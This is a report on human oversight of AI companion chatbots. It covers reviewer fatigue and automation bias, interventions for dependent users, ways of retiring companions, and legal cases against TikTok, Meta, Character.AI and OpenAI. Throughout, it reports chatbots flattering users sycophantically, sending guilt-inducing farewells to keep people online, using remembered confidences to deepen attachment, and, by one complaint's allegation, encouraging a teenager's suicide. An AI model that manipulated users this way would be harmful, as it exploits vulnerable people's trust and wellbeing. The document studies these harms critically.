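### Three months with eight tutors

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who, as part of their ordinary jobs, oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

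The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers gave them a new interface with five added features and revised the assistant's instructions once in response to their comments.

The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for discussing cases with each other. They liked receiving comments on their own feedback but wanted them more often. After the changes, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery. The tutors still doubted that their work had an effect, and Faas and colleagues think no interface can fix this unless the tutors' comments regularly change the system.

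A safety team can't copy the filter directly. Tutors used it to find the conversations that interested them most. If the company's reviewers did the same, nobody would read dull conversations like Lena's five-minute chats. The company could let reviewers choose the order of their cases but not which cases to skip. It could also send them a short note each month on what changed because of their decisions.

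The tutors had no agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. One noticed that behaviour that looked like a problem in one chat looked like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to decide what the assistant ought to do. For the company, this means defining dependence in writing, with examples, before buying review software.

The discussion page also affects privacy. Before it existed, tutors shared anonymised chats through private channels. People who read strange or upsetting conversations will want to talk about them, and if a company gives them no approved place to do so, they may share users' private information in group chats.

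This was a small study of a low-stakes task, and tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. The researchers recorded how tutors felt about the work but not how many problems they caught, and reviewers can enjoy the job more without doing it better.

### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the ironies of automation, that as a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and so is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues say that AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, have the same effect on the people who approve those steps.

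The paper cites research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, loss of skill and, in essay writers, reduced brain connectivity. It also cites software developers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to review. But much of this evidence comes from people who hand their own work to an AI, and the paper is explicitly about users who double as overseers. A reviewer who reads a conversation and forms her own view still practises the skill she needs. The argument applies to her more directly if she works from machine-written summaries and mostly clicks "agree".

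The phrase also combines problems that develop at different speeds. Tiredness can build up within a shift, and rest relieves it. Automation bias can appear in a single session, as it did among the radiologists, so it doesn't show that anyone's ability has declined. Loss of skill would take months or years, and researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly to show it. The tutors' boredom is consistent with the argument, but nobody measured whether their judgment got worse.

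Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that approving an agent's actions is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The mammography experiment offers some support to both sides. Experience partly protected radiologists, but even very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. New reviewers who never learn to judge conversations without a machine may not gain even that partial protection.

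The paper's warning about training is easier to apply. If a company retrains its classifier on reviewers' decisions, every case that a tired reviewer wrongly marks harmless trains the classifier not to flag similar users. Reviewers would then see fewer such cases and have less chance to correct the mistake. The company should therefore retrain only on decisions that a second person has checked.

### Remedies and their costs

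The company's starting point is the better classifier, with 2,350 flags a week and 13 reviewers.

Having reviewers record a judgment before they see the score is the protection that takes the least staff time. If it adds a minute per case, it takes 39 hours a week, or a little more than one extra reviewer. But reviewers would still know that every case in the queue was flagged. To make them less sure of this, the company could add one unflagged user for every four flagged ones, which would take about three more reviewers. This would rarely find anyone the classifier had missed, since only about one in 6,650 unflagged users is overreliant. Reviewers would also be reading the conversations of nearly 600 people a week whom nobody has reason to worry about, so the company should include only users who have agreed to this.

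Planted cases, whose answers the company already knows, show whether reviewers are paying attention. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is hard to prove because the correct decision is often unknown. Planted cases solve that problem only if experts agree on the answers. Clinicians disagree over concerning replies, which suggests that the planted cases will be obvious ones. If planted cases made up 5% of the queue, each week they would take about 20 hours to review and each reviewer would get nine. That is too few to judge anyone on, so the company should look at several months of results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. A missed case should lead to a break or more training rather than a pay cut, because reviewers who fear for their pay will learn to spot the planted cases.

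Having two people review every case would double the staff to 26. The company could instead send a second reviewer all the cases that the first wants to pursue, along with a random tenth of those the first dismisses. If first reviewers were always right, second reviewers would get about 1,450 cases a week, which would require eight more people. Disagreements take extra time to settle, but *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderators on Reddit, notes that disputed cases help a community set precedents. The company can add its own disputed cases to the written examples.

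Limiting review hours is simple but expensive. Cutting each reviewer's time from 30 hours a week to 20 would raise the number of reviewers needed from 13 to 20. The right limit depends on the work, so the company should check whether reviewers miss more planted cases late in a shift. It can also check whether their decisions get faster when the cases are no easier. Rotating reviewers through testing and answering complaints gives them a rest from the queue, though each move takes training time and reviewers lose some familiarity with the cases. Judging conversations without machine assistance for a few hours a month would help them keep their ability to judge cases on their own.

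Reviewers in the urgent queue read about suicide and abuse, and some will learn that a person whose messages they read has died. They need to be able to hand over a case without explaining why, take paid time off after a bad one, and talk to a counsellor who doesn't report to their manager. If the company limits urgent cases to half of each reviewer's hours, it has to train twice as many people for that queue. Total review hours stay the same, because those reviewers can spend the other half on cases like Lena's.

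## Intervening without doing further harm

If the psychologist decides that Lena's case needs a response, the company could do anything from showing her a reminder to closing her account. Strong responses can take away something a person relies on, while weak ones may achieve nothing, even though the company could still report that it had acted.

The company also has to decide whether to intervene with individual users or change the product. If many users return minutes after saying goodbye because of how the assistant replied, asking each of them to use it less would not fix the cause.

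The table lists the responses roughly from weakest to strongest, with illustrative triggers.

| Response | Trigger | Evidence so far | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder or notice | Use passes a limit the user chose, or a legal timer runs out | "This is an AI" notices had no measurable effect in single chats; no known trial of repeated reminders in companion apps | Distress in isolated users |
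| Changed replies | A harmful reply recurs across users, or one user keeps handing over decisions | Trials show that flattery and warmth affect people; none has changed them for users who are already dependent | A familiar companion suddenly seems cold |
| Friction | The user opens the app more often than they want to | Fewer openings of social media apps | Delay in a crisis |
| Time limit | The user has tried to cut down and failed | Self-set limits reduce social media use; little sign of better general well-being | Exclusion at a bad moment; a move to another service |
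| Memory limit | The assistant uses old confidences to keep someone talking | Almost no effect on attachment in a month-long trial | Loss of safety information |
| Human contact | Isolation or, for contacting others without consent, danger to life | Texting a peer made students less lonely | Loss of privacy; contact with the wrong person |
| Suspension for one user | Serious harm continues after milder measures | No known trial | Loss of support; grief |
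| Withdrawal for everyone | The company can't make a model or feature safe | No known trial | The same, for many people at once |

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Several laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI, but two large experiments suggest that this does little to protect people from influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" changed none of the measured outcomes. Banners warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong made people trust it less and feel less inclined to return, but did not reliably make them less certain that they had been in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. These warnings may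 still have a small benefit, because the margins of error for the effect on certainty extended slightly past the smallest effect the researchers had decided would matter.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may work better than labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label made little difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

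This finding is hard to apply to an AI companion. If the company knows that a farewell is meant to keep people online, it should remove the message instead of labelling it. There is no instruction to disclose if the assistant learned to flatter during training.

Both experiments covered a single conversation and did not measure loneliness or attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that repeated reminders could hurt isolated users. These users already know that their companion is software, and some confide in it for that reason. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could lead someone to think of death as a way to join the chatbot. They did not run a trial, so nobody knows how often this might happen. Still,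 companies should avoid interrupting a conversation about despair with a timed reminder. Where the law fixes the interval, they can at least choose gentler wording.

### Break reminders, friction and time limits

The evidence on screen-time tools is better, but it comes from phones, games and social media. Tools that people set up for themselves have generally worked better than limits set by someone else.

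By default, TikTok showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. In its tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). TikTok measured the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust. An overseer can recognise a token intervention by a measure like this, which tracks the company's reputation instead of how much people use the product.

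*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of full-screen reminders that appeared when people passed a limit they had chosen. People could dismiss the reminder and carry on. Among 70 iPhone users, those with the reminders spent about 29 minutes less a day on their most problematic app than the control group. They also rated their phone use as less problematic, but their scores on a questionnaire about problematic social media use did not fall significantly. An earlier paper on the same project found no significant effect on overall well-being, mood or stress, although stress fell among people whose phone use had been most problematic.

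A trial by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song was more encouraging. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that 89% of people given an optional tool for setting daily limits used it, and that their social media use fell persistently compared with a control group. When people used social media less, they also reported fewer behaviours associated with addiction, such as losing sleep.

Friction makes an app slightly harder to open. The app one sec, for example, imposes a short wait and lets the user turn back. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment with 280 people in which one sec reduced openings of the chosen apps by 57% over six weeks. Haliburton, Grüning and Riedel followed users for an average of 13.4 weeks and found that they took breaks from the tool but quickly recovered from overuse when they returned to it.

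Many people stop using digital self-control tools altogether. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* reports that 252 of an app's 472 daily users had turned off its reminders or set the threshold too high to trigger them. A company should therefore check that a measure is still running before judging whether it works.

Strict limits can fail too. *Before You Scroll Again* also cites a review in which lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. In 2019, China limited under-18s to 1.5 hours of video games on ordinary days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The researchers tracked accounts, so they could not tell whether children had switched to a parent's account.

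Cutting down may also help more than stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their phones and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups became more satisfied with life and less depressed and anxious than people who used their phones as usual. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. However, participants reported their own phone use, which people often misjudge.

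None of these trials involved a companion chatbot. Unlike a lockout on a video feed, one on a chatbot could cut off someone who is explaining why they want to die, so any pause or limit needs an exception for crises. A pause triggered by session length would also miss Lena's short visits.

Friction inside a conversation could target Lena's reliance more directly. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) calls friction productive when it directs effort towards the task or the user's own reasoning. The researchers rejected shaking text and random capital letters, which only made replies harder to read. When Lena asks how she should feel about a message from her mother, the assistant could ask her to write her own view before it answers. It is still unknown whether this would make her less dependent.

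### Changing the replies

Changing the assistant's replies can remove a cause of the problem without relying on the user's willpower. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer several perspectives, or ask questions before taking a side, but they tested neither approach.

Making an assistant less warm will not necessarily make people less attached to it, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The company needs to check that the new replies sound more restrained and also measure users' attachment for several weeks after the change.

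Sudden changes to a chatbot can upset users. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when a sensitive or emotional topic came up, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The new model's replies may have been safer, but the switch could come just as someone was disclosing something painful. In Reddit posts studied in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), some users treated such a shift as a generic chatbot taking over from their companion. The company can reduce the shock by explaining the change beforehand and keeping the assistant kind while it becomes less flattering.

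### The memory dilemma

Suppose a 15-year-old tells the assistant at 11 p.m. that she wants to die, and the next morning asks it for help with maths. If the assistant has memory, it can ask whether she is safe. But it can also use that memory every day to bring up something she has confided, until she feels that it knows her better than her friends do.

According to Roeingh, the proposed EU KIDS Act would limit memory on the grounds that it lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But memory made almost no difference to attachment in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. The benefit of turning memory off is therefore uncertain, while safety information is lost immediately.

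The company could store practical facts, personal confidences and safety notes separately to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. A safety note might record only that the girl mentioned suicidal thoughts on Tuesday, that she received a crisis number, and that the note expires in 30 days. The assistant could use the note to check on her, but not to claim that it had worried about her all night. A clinician should decide what these notes may contain.

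This arrangement can also fail. The software may miss a disclosure, or mistake a character in someone's novel for a real person and write a note about them. If the girl finds the note, she may stop confiding in anyone. Testers can run scripted conversations over two days and count how often the assistant fails to recall a danger and how often it uses a safety note for another purpose.

For adults, the company should try limiting specific uses of memory before erasing any of it. One Reddit user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study accused a platform of wiping a companion's memories of their bond. To someone who believes they share a bond with a companion, a memory limit may feel much like losing the companion.

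### Bringing in another person

Suggesting that a user call a friend is a much milder intervention than contacting their family, which is among the strongest. A trial with first-semester students offers some support for the milder kind. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal. But suggesting a call to a friend is little use to someone who has none, so the company would do better to point them to a staffed helpline or a local group.

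A company is justified in contacting someone without the user's agreement only when a life may be in danger or the law requires it. Even then, it can contact the wrong person. Lena may have listed her mother as her emergency contact, even though she turns to the assistant because of her mother's messages. Users should be able to choose a contact for this purpose and change it easily.

### Three abrupt withdrawals

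Suspension and withdrawal may be necessary when nothing milder stops the harm. Three cases show what can happen when a companion disappears.

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine relationships at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. She recruited them through an online forum, which probably attracted the most attached users. Most participants experienced the loss as a death, whether metaphorical or literal, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it elsewhere. According to Scientific American, the warning gave people a chance to say goodbye, though Banks still encountered "deep grief".

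OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days, after protests. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user regretted having had no chance to say goodbye to "Hugh". Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also made demands about rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Some of the anger therefore seems to have been about how OpenAI made the change.

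Only 381 accounts wrote those posts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu's larger sample of 61,846 posts, collected up to March 2026, came from the same hashtag and has the same selection problem. Many users also called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that earlier research had not measured whether this was true.

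In China, Doubao and Qwen ended their companion features on 15 July 2026, when the new rules took effect. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Qwen shut its feature down at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. Li, a 24-year-old student who had at times talked to her Doubao character for more than five hours a day, said it had helped her out of self-doubt. She tried to recreate it on other platforms but was disappointed each time. Tang, who used a character to develop stories, gave up on Maoxiang because of its adverts and because its characters didn't stay in role. Letting users transfer a character does little to help them if it no longer seems like the same character afterwards.

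Another user, Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character modelled on her former boyfriend. She had become addicted to the chats, and they made her cling to the past. She still wanted to use the feature after Doubao ended it. She grieved, joined a protest group and paid for a replacement elsewhere.

These cases can't show how many people were harmed or for how long. The researchers and reporters had no comparison group of similar users who kept their companions, and people who felt relieved or indifferent were less likely to speak up. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology in the study, though less than a pet. Their predictions can't show how they would actually feel. Chen may also be better off in a year. A future withdrawal could provide better evidence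 if the company surveyed a random sample of users before announcing it and again several months after it took effect.

### Ending a companion that people are attached to

A stop button normally has to work immediately, but when users are attached to an AI companion, the company should treat stopping the harm and ending the relationship as separate decisions. If the companion starts urging people to leave their partners, the head of oversight can disable that behaviour within minutes and leave the rest running. She needs to remove the whole companion at once only if she can't isolate the harmful behaviour.

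A planned ending can be slower. The company might follow this illustrative timetable:

1. Sixty days before the end, it announces the date, the reason and whether the decision is final. It stops letting people create new companions.
2. From that day, users can download their conversations in a readable form, or delete them. They can also choose an earlier date to finish.
3. Over the following weeks, it switches off features in stages, beginning with messages the companion sends unprompted.
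4. In the last week, trained staff are available to talk. Any farewell from the companion has passed the same tests for guilt and pleading as its other replies.
5. For 90 days afterwards, downloads and support remain available.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought they could reverse a loss often got stuck trying to do so, so it is important to tell users clearly whether the ending is final. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, although they may just have been more ready to leave. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o after protests in August 2025 may have made the model's later retirement harder to accept, because protest had worked once.

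Data export has a drawback too. One Reddit user kept loading saved conversations into new versions of a companion, watched each attempt fail, and felt unable to stop. But withholding the records would deny people access to their own words. China's rules already let users copy or delete their chat histories, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The company could provide a plain record for reading without promising that it will bring the companion back.

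Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed interfaces for ending AI companions, including a cloud-shaped companion whose lifespan is limited from the start. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, they have not tested the designs with users. Nobody knows how much notice is best either, since a long countdown could prolong distress. A company retiring a companion could randomly assign users 30 or 60 days' notice and compare their sleep, distress and contact with other people three months later.

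### The charge of paternalism

Many adults know that their companion is software and want to keep it. An overseer who interferes may be putting her own idea of a good life before theirs, and people with the fewest alternatives may be hurt most by the interference. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who feels more at ease with an AI that doesn't lose patience when she repeats a question. A therapist makes a similar point in the headline of TechRadar's interview, *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'*. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports experimental research by De Freitas in which brief conversations with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

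Those who favour intervention reply that short-term comfort can lead to long-term isolation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and an observational study can't rule out that people already losing contact with others turned to companions. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports a Stanford study suggesting that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with small social networks. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a Finnish study in which Replika users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups'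 posts. These studies justify offering help and watching for harm, but they are too weak to justify taking a companion away from a contented adult.

The objection is much weaker against removing manipulation. If a companion stops making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, they still have the companion and can leave it more easily. The objection is also weak in Lena's case, because she has tried to cut down three times and the company would be helping her do so. It is strongest in Farid's case, where an overseer's only evidence of a problem would be his long evenings with the assistant and his fondness for it.

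Steering people towards human contact can be paternalistic too, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge, because not everyone has access to a community that accepts them. The company should therefore ask individual adults before restricting their use, unless there is immediate danger or the law requires the restriction. It can improve the product for everyone without asking each user, but it should tell users what it has changed.

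### A graduated response for Lena

The psychologist first messages Lena to explain how the company noticed her pattern of use and who has read her conversations, and to ask whether she would like help. The psychologist doesn't call her dependent. If Lena declines, the company closes the case, deletes the file and tells her where to find the tools in case she changes her mind.

Suppose she accepts. The figures and time limits below are illustrative.

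| Stage | What changes | When to go further | When to ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2: her own limit | Lena chooses 12 visits a day, and a reminder appears when she passes it | She passes it on more than half the days and still wants to cut down | Two weeks within the limit, and she feels in control |
| Weeks 3–6: changed replies and friction | The assistant asks for her own view before advising her on her feelings; after the twelfth visit, it opens with a 20-second delay | Lost sleep, or another warning at work | Four weeks with no failed attempt to cut down and no new trouble at work |
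| Weeks 7–10: human support | A counsellor speaks with her weekly; she may involve a friend of her choice | Serious harm continues, and she agrees to a pause | Lena and the counsellor agree that she can manage without the calls |
| Up to seven days: partial suspension | Emotional advice is off during working hours; practical help stays on | The counsellor refers her to outside care instead of extending the pause | The seven days end, or Lena cancels with a day's notice |

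Crisis help stays available without delay at every stage. If Lena mentions suicide, her case moves to the urgent queue.

In the first two weeks, Lena passes her limit on nine days, so she agrees to the second stage. By week six, she is down to ten visits a day. She might have moved to another chatbot, so the psychologist asks about that, and about her work and her mother. Lena says she hasn't used another one, and that she answered four of her mother's last five messages without help. Her manager has given her no more warnings.

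The company removes the 20-second delay first and keeps the changed replies for another two weeks. If it removed both at once, it couldn't tell which one she still needed. If her visits climb back to 20 a day and she is struggling to stop, the psychologist can offer the delay again, but she doesn't need it if they climb because she has a new project at work.

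## Checking from outside whether oversight works

Lena went from 26 visits a day to ten, but her case alone can't show that the company's help caused the change. The company noticed her when her use was at its worst, and many people improve from their worst point without help. Her manager's warning may have reduced her visits as much as the 20-second delay did.

### Why counts of activity are not enough

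Companies can easily count what their overseers do. The example company could truthfully report that its staff reviewed 122,000 flags last year without knowing whether fewer people became dependent. A count of warnings can rise when the warnings fail, because someone who ignores the first one will see a second. Counts of overrides are also a poor measure of whether oversight works, as the Polish job centres and the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment showed.

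A record of an override may also contain little information about the decision behind it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), posted on a discussion forum hosted by the Commission, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running or whether there was still time to intervene. Another contributor points out that the software has to save some of these facts at the time because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

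Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways it can do so: people take over when the system fails, people catch its errors, or people and the system together do better than either would alone. The third also requires reducing the harm that overseers themselves cause. If reviewers help 100 dependent users but scare 30 others away from crisis support, an assessment has to include both groups.

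### Measuring the difference oversight makes

Suppose 3.0% of the company's users say in January that they have tried and failed to cut down. The company introduces human review, and by June the figure is 2.4%. Among a million users, that looks like 6,000 fewer people in difficulty.

Suppose the company had instead introduced review for a randomly chosen half of its users and left the other half until July. Suppose the figure also fell in the waiting half, from 3.0% to 2.5%, perhaps because people go out more in June. Review would then account for only 0.1 percentage points of the drop, or 1,000 people per million users.

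To detect a difference that small, the company would need about 375,000 survey answers from each half, according to the formula used earlier for prevalence. Most users never meet a reviewer, so any benefit to the few who do almost disappears in the average.

Randomising among flagged users is much easier. When a company has more non-urgent flags than its reviewers can handle, it can choose at random which cases they read first. If 30% of those still waiting after three months report a failed attempt to cut down, compared with 24% of those reviewed, the company needs about 855 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It must count everyone it assigned to review, including people who declined help, because otherwise it would be comparing the most motivated users with everybody else.

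Both groups should get the same automatic reminders, so that the comparison measures what the human reviewers add. It will still miss some of their work, because if a reviewer spots a guilt-inducing farewell and an engineer removes it for everyone, the waiting group benefits too. The company can measure such fixes by releasing the new version to randomly chosen groups in turn. Neither method can measure deaths and other very rare harms at a company of this size, so the company has to investigate each one.

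### TikTok's withheld safeguard

A randomised comparison leaves some people without protection, and a TikTok experiment shows how serious that can be. According to a sealed court document described by Fortune (2026), TikTok switched off a safeguard for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people at the time. The safeguard was meant to break up runs of harmful videos.

One of those users was 16-year-old Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022. According to a senators' letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, TikTok had placed him in the experiment the month before. In an internal review, TikTok reportedly found that 73% of the 7,563 videos he watched in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. His death can't tell us whether the safeguard would have saved him, but comparing users with and without it could show whether it reduced other users' exposure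 to such videos. An outside assessor should therefore ask for the results of any experiment like this.

The senators accepted that companies commonly test whether safety measures work. But they objected that TikTok seemed fixated on whether the safeguard would reduce engagement, and that the control group included minors, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026). The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026) reports that a New York lawsuit alleges TikTok gave a "placebo" that didn't work to some young people who tried to turn on a safety feature.

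Withholding a safety measure from some users is defensible only while the company doesn't know whether it helps, and only within limits. The company should exclude minors and anyone who shows signs of being in danger from the experiment, judge the measure by its effect on harm, and decide in advance what result would end the experiment. Anyone who switches on a safety tool should always get the real tool, not a dummy version. Introducing the measure in stages also ensures that everyone eventually gets it.

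### What an outside assessor should request

| Request | How to use it | Sign of nominal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Check each rating against evidence about the same harm | One rating covers several harms, or rests on figures about something else |
| Rejected and delayed releases | Read the objections before each launch and find out what followed | Nobody has ever delayed a launch, and objections get no written answer |
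| Missed cases | Start from people who came to harm and trace what the company knew | The company knows only about cases its classifier flagged |
| Reviewer error rates | Have outsiders judge a random sample again, without the earlier answers | The accuracy figure comes from reviewers who could see the machine's label |
| Engagement targets | Compare bonuses and product plans with the company's written limits on harm | Staff earn more when use rises and nothing when harm falls |
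| Actions taken | Follow a random sample of alarms to the end | Files end with "reviewed" or "noted", and the product stays the same |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A company that tests early may have no rejected releases because it dropped its worst ideas long before launch. The assessor should therefore also ask what doubts people raised, such as the testers' sense that GPT-4o was "slightly off".

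TikTok's 2025 risk assessment is an example of the first row. It acknowledges that watching many similar videos can harm well-being even when each one follows the rules. But *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the assessment rates this harm only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. The assessment rates the category's risk as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

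TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to prevent runs of similar videos that are allowed but may do harm when repeated. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It supports the "Medium" rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion covers videos that break no rule, so the number of removals can't show whether a teenager still gets five videos in a row about feeling hopeless. Isola adds that TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

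### The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission can demand much of this material from very large platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In 2026 it used the Act against addictive design.

The European Commission started with TikTok on 6 February. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Tracking how often people open the app would pick out someone like Lena. The Commission also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to use. TikTok's own tests support the finding about screen-time tools, since its 60-minute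 prompt cut daily use by about a minute and a half.

On 10 July the European Commission reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), adds that tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page do not seem to be enough. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender less dependent on engagement. The announcement does not estimate how much compulsive use these features cause or how far the changes would reduce it.

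The third case, announced on 6 November, concerns TikTok's recommender. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the suspected harm came from repetition. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission now wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch.

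The investigators looked at what TikTok's feed showed after someone used the safeguard, which comes closer to testing whether it works than checking TikTok's paperwork would. One official said they didn't need the exact algorithm. However, the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. How narrow a feed is measures only what users are exposed to, so the link to their mental health still depends on other research.

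TikTok rejects the findings, calling the February ones "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta case as contestable and finds the decision easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

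The Commission announced all three sets of findings as preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Allegations, settlements and verdicts in the United States

American courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, but what a case establishes depends on how far it goes. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A settlement ends the dispute, usually without deciding who was right. Only a verdict or judgment decides whether the company is liable, and an appeal can still overturn it.

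In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, assuming her allegations were true without testing them. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

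In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle her case and others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five lawsuits by families.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, said Adam had broken its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both figures are right, the system repeatedly detected the danger and responded, but he still died. Because the figures count only what the system did, they can't show what a human reviewer could have changed.

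Lawsuits over social media design have reached jury verdicts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms. Meta and YouTube disputed the verdicts against them.

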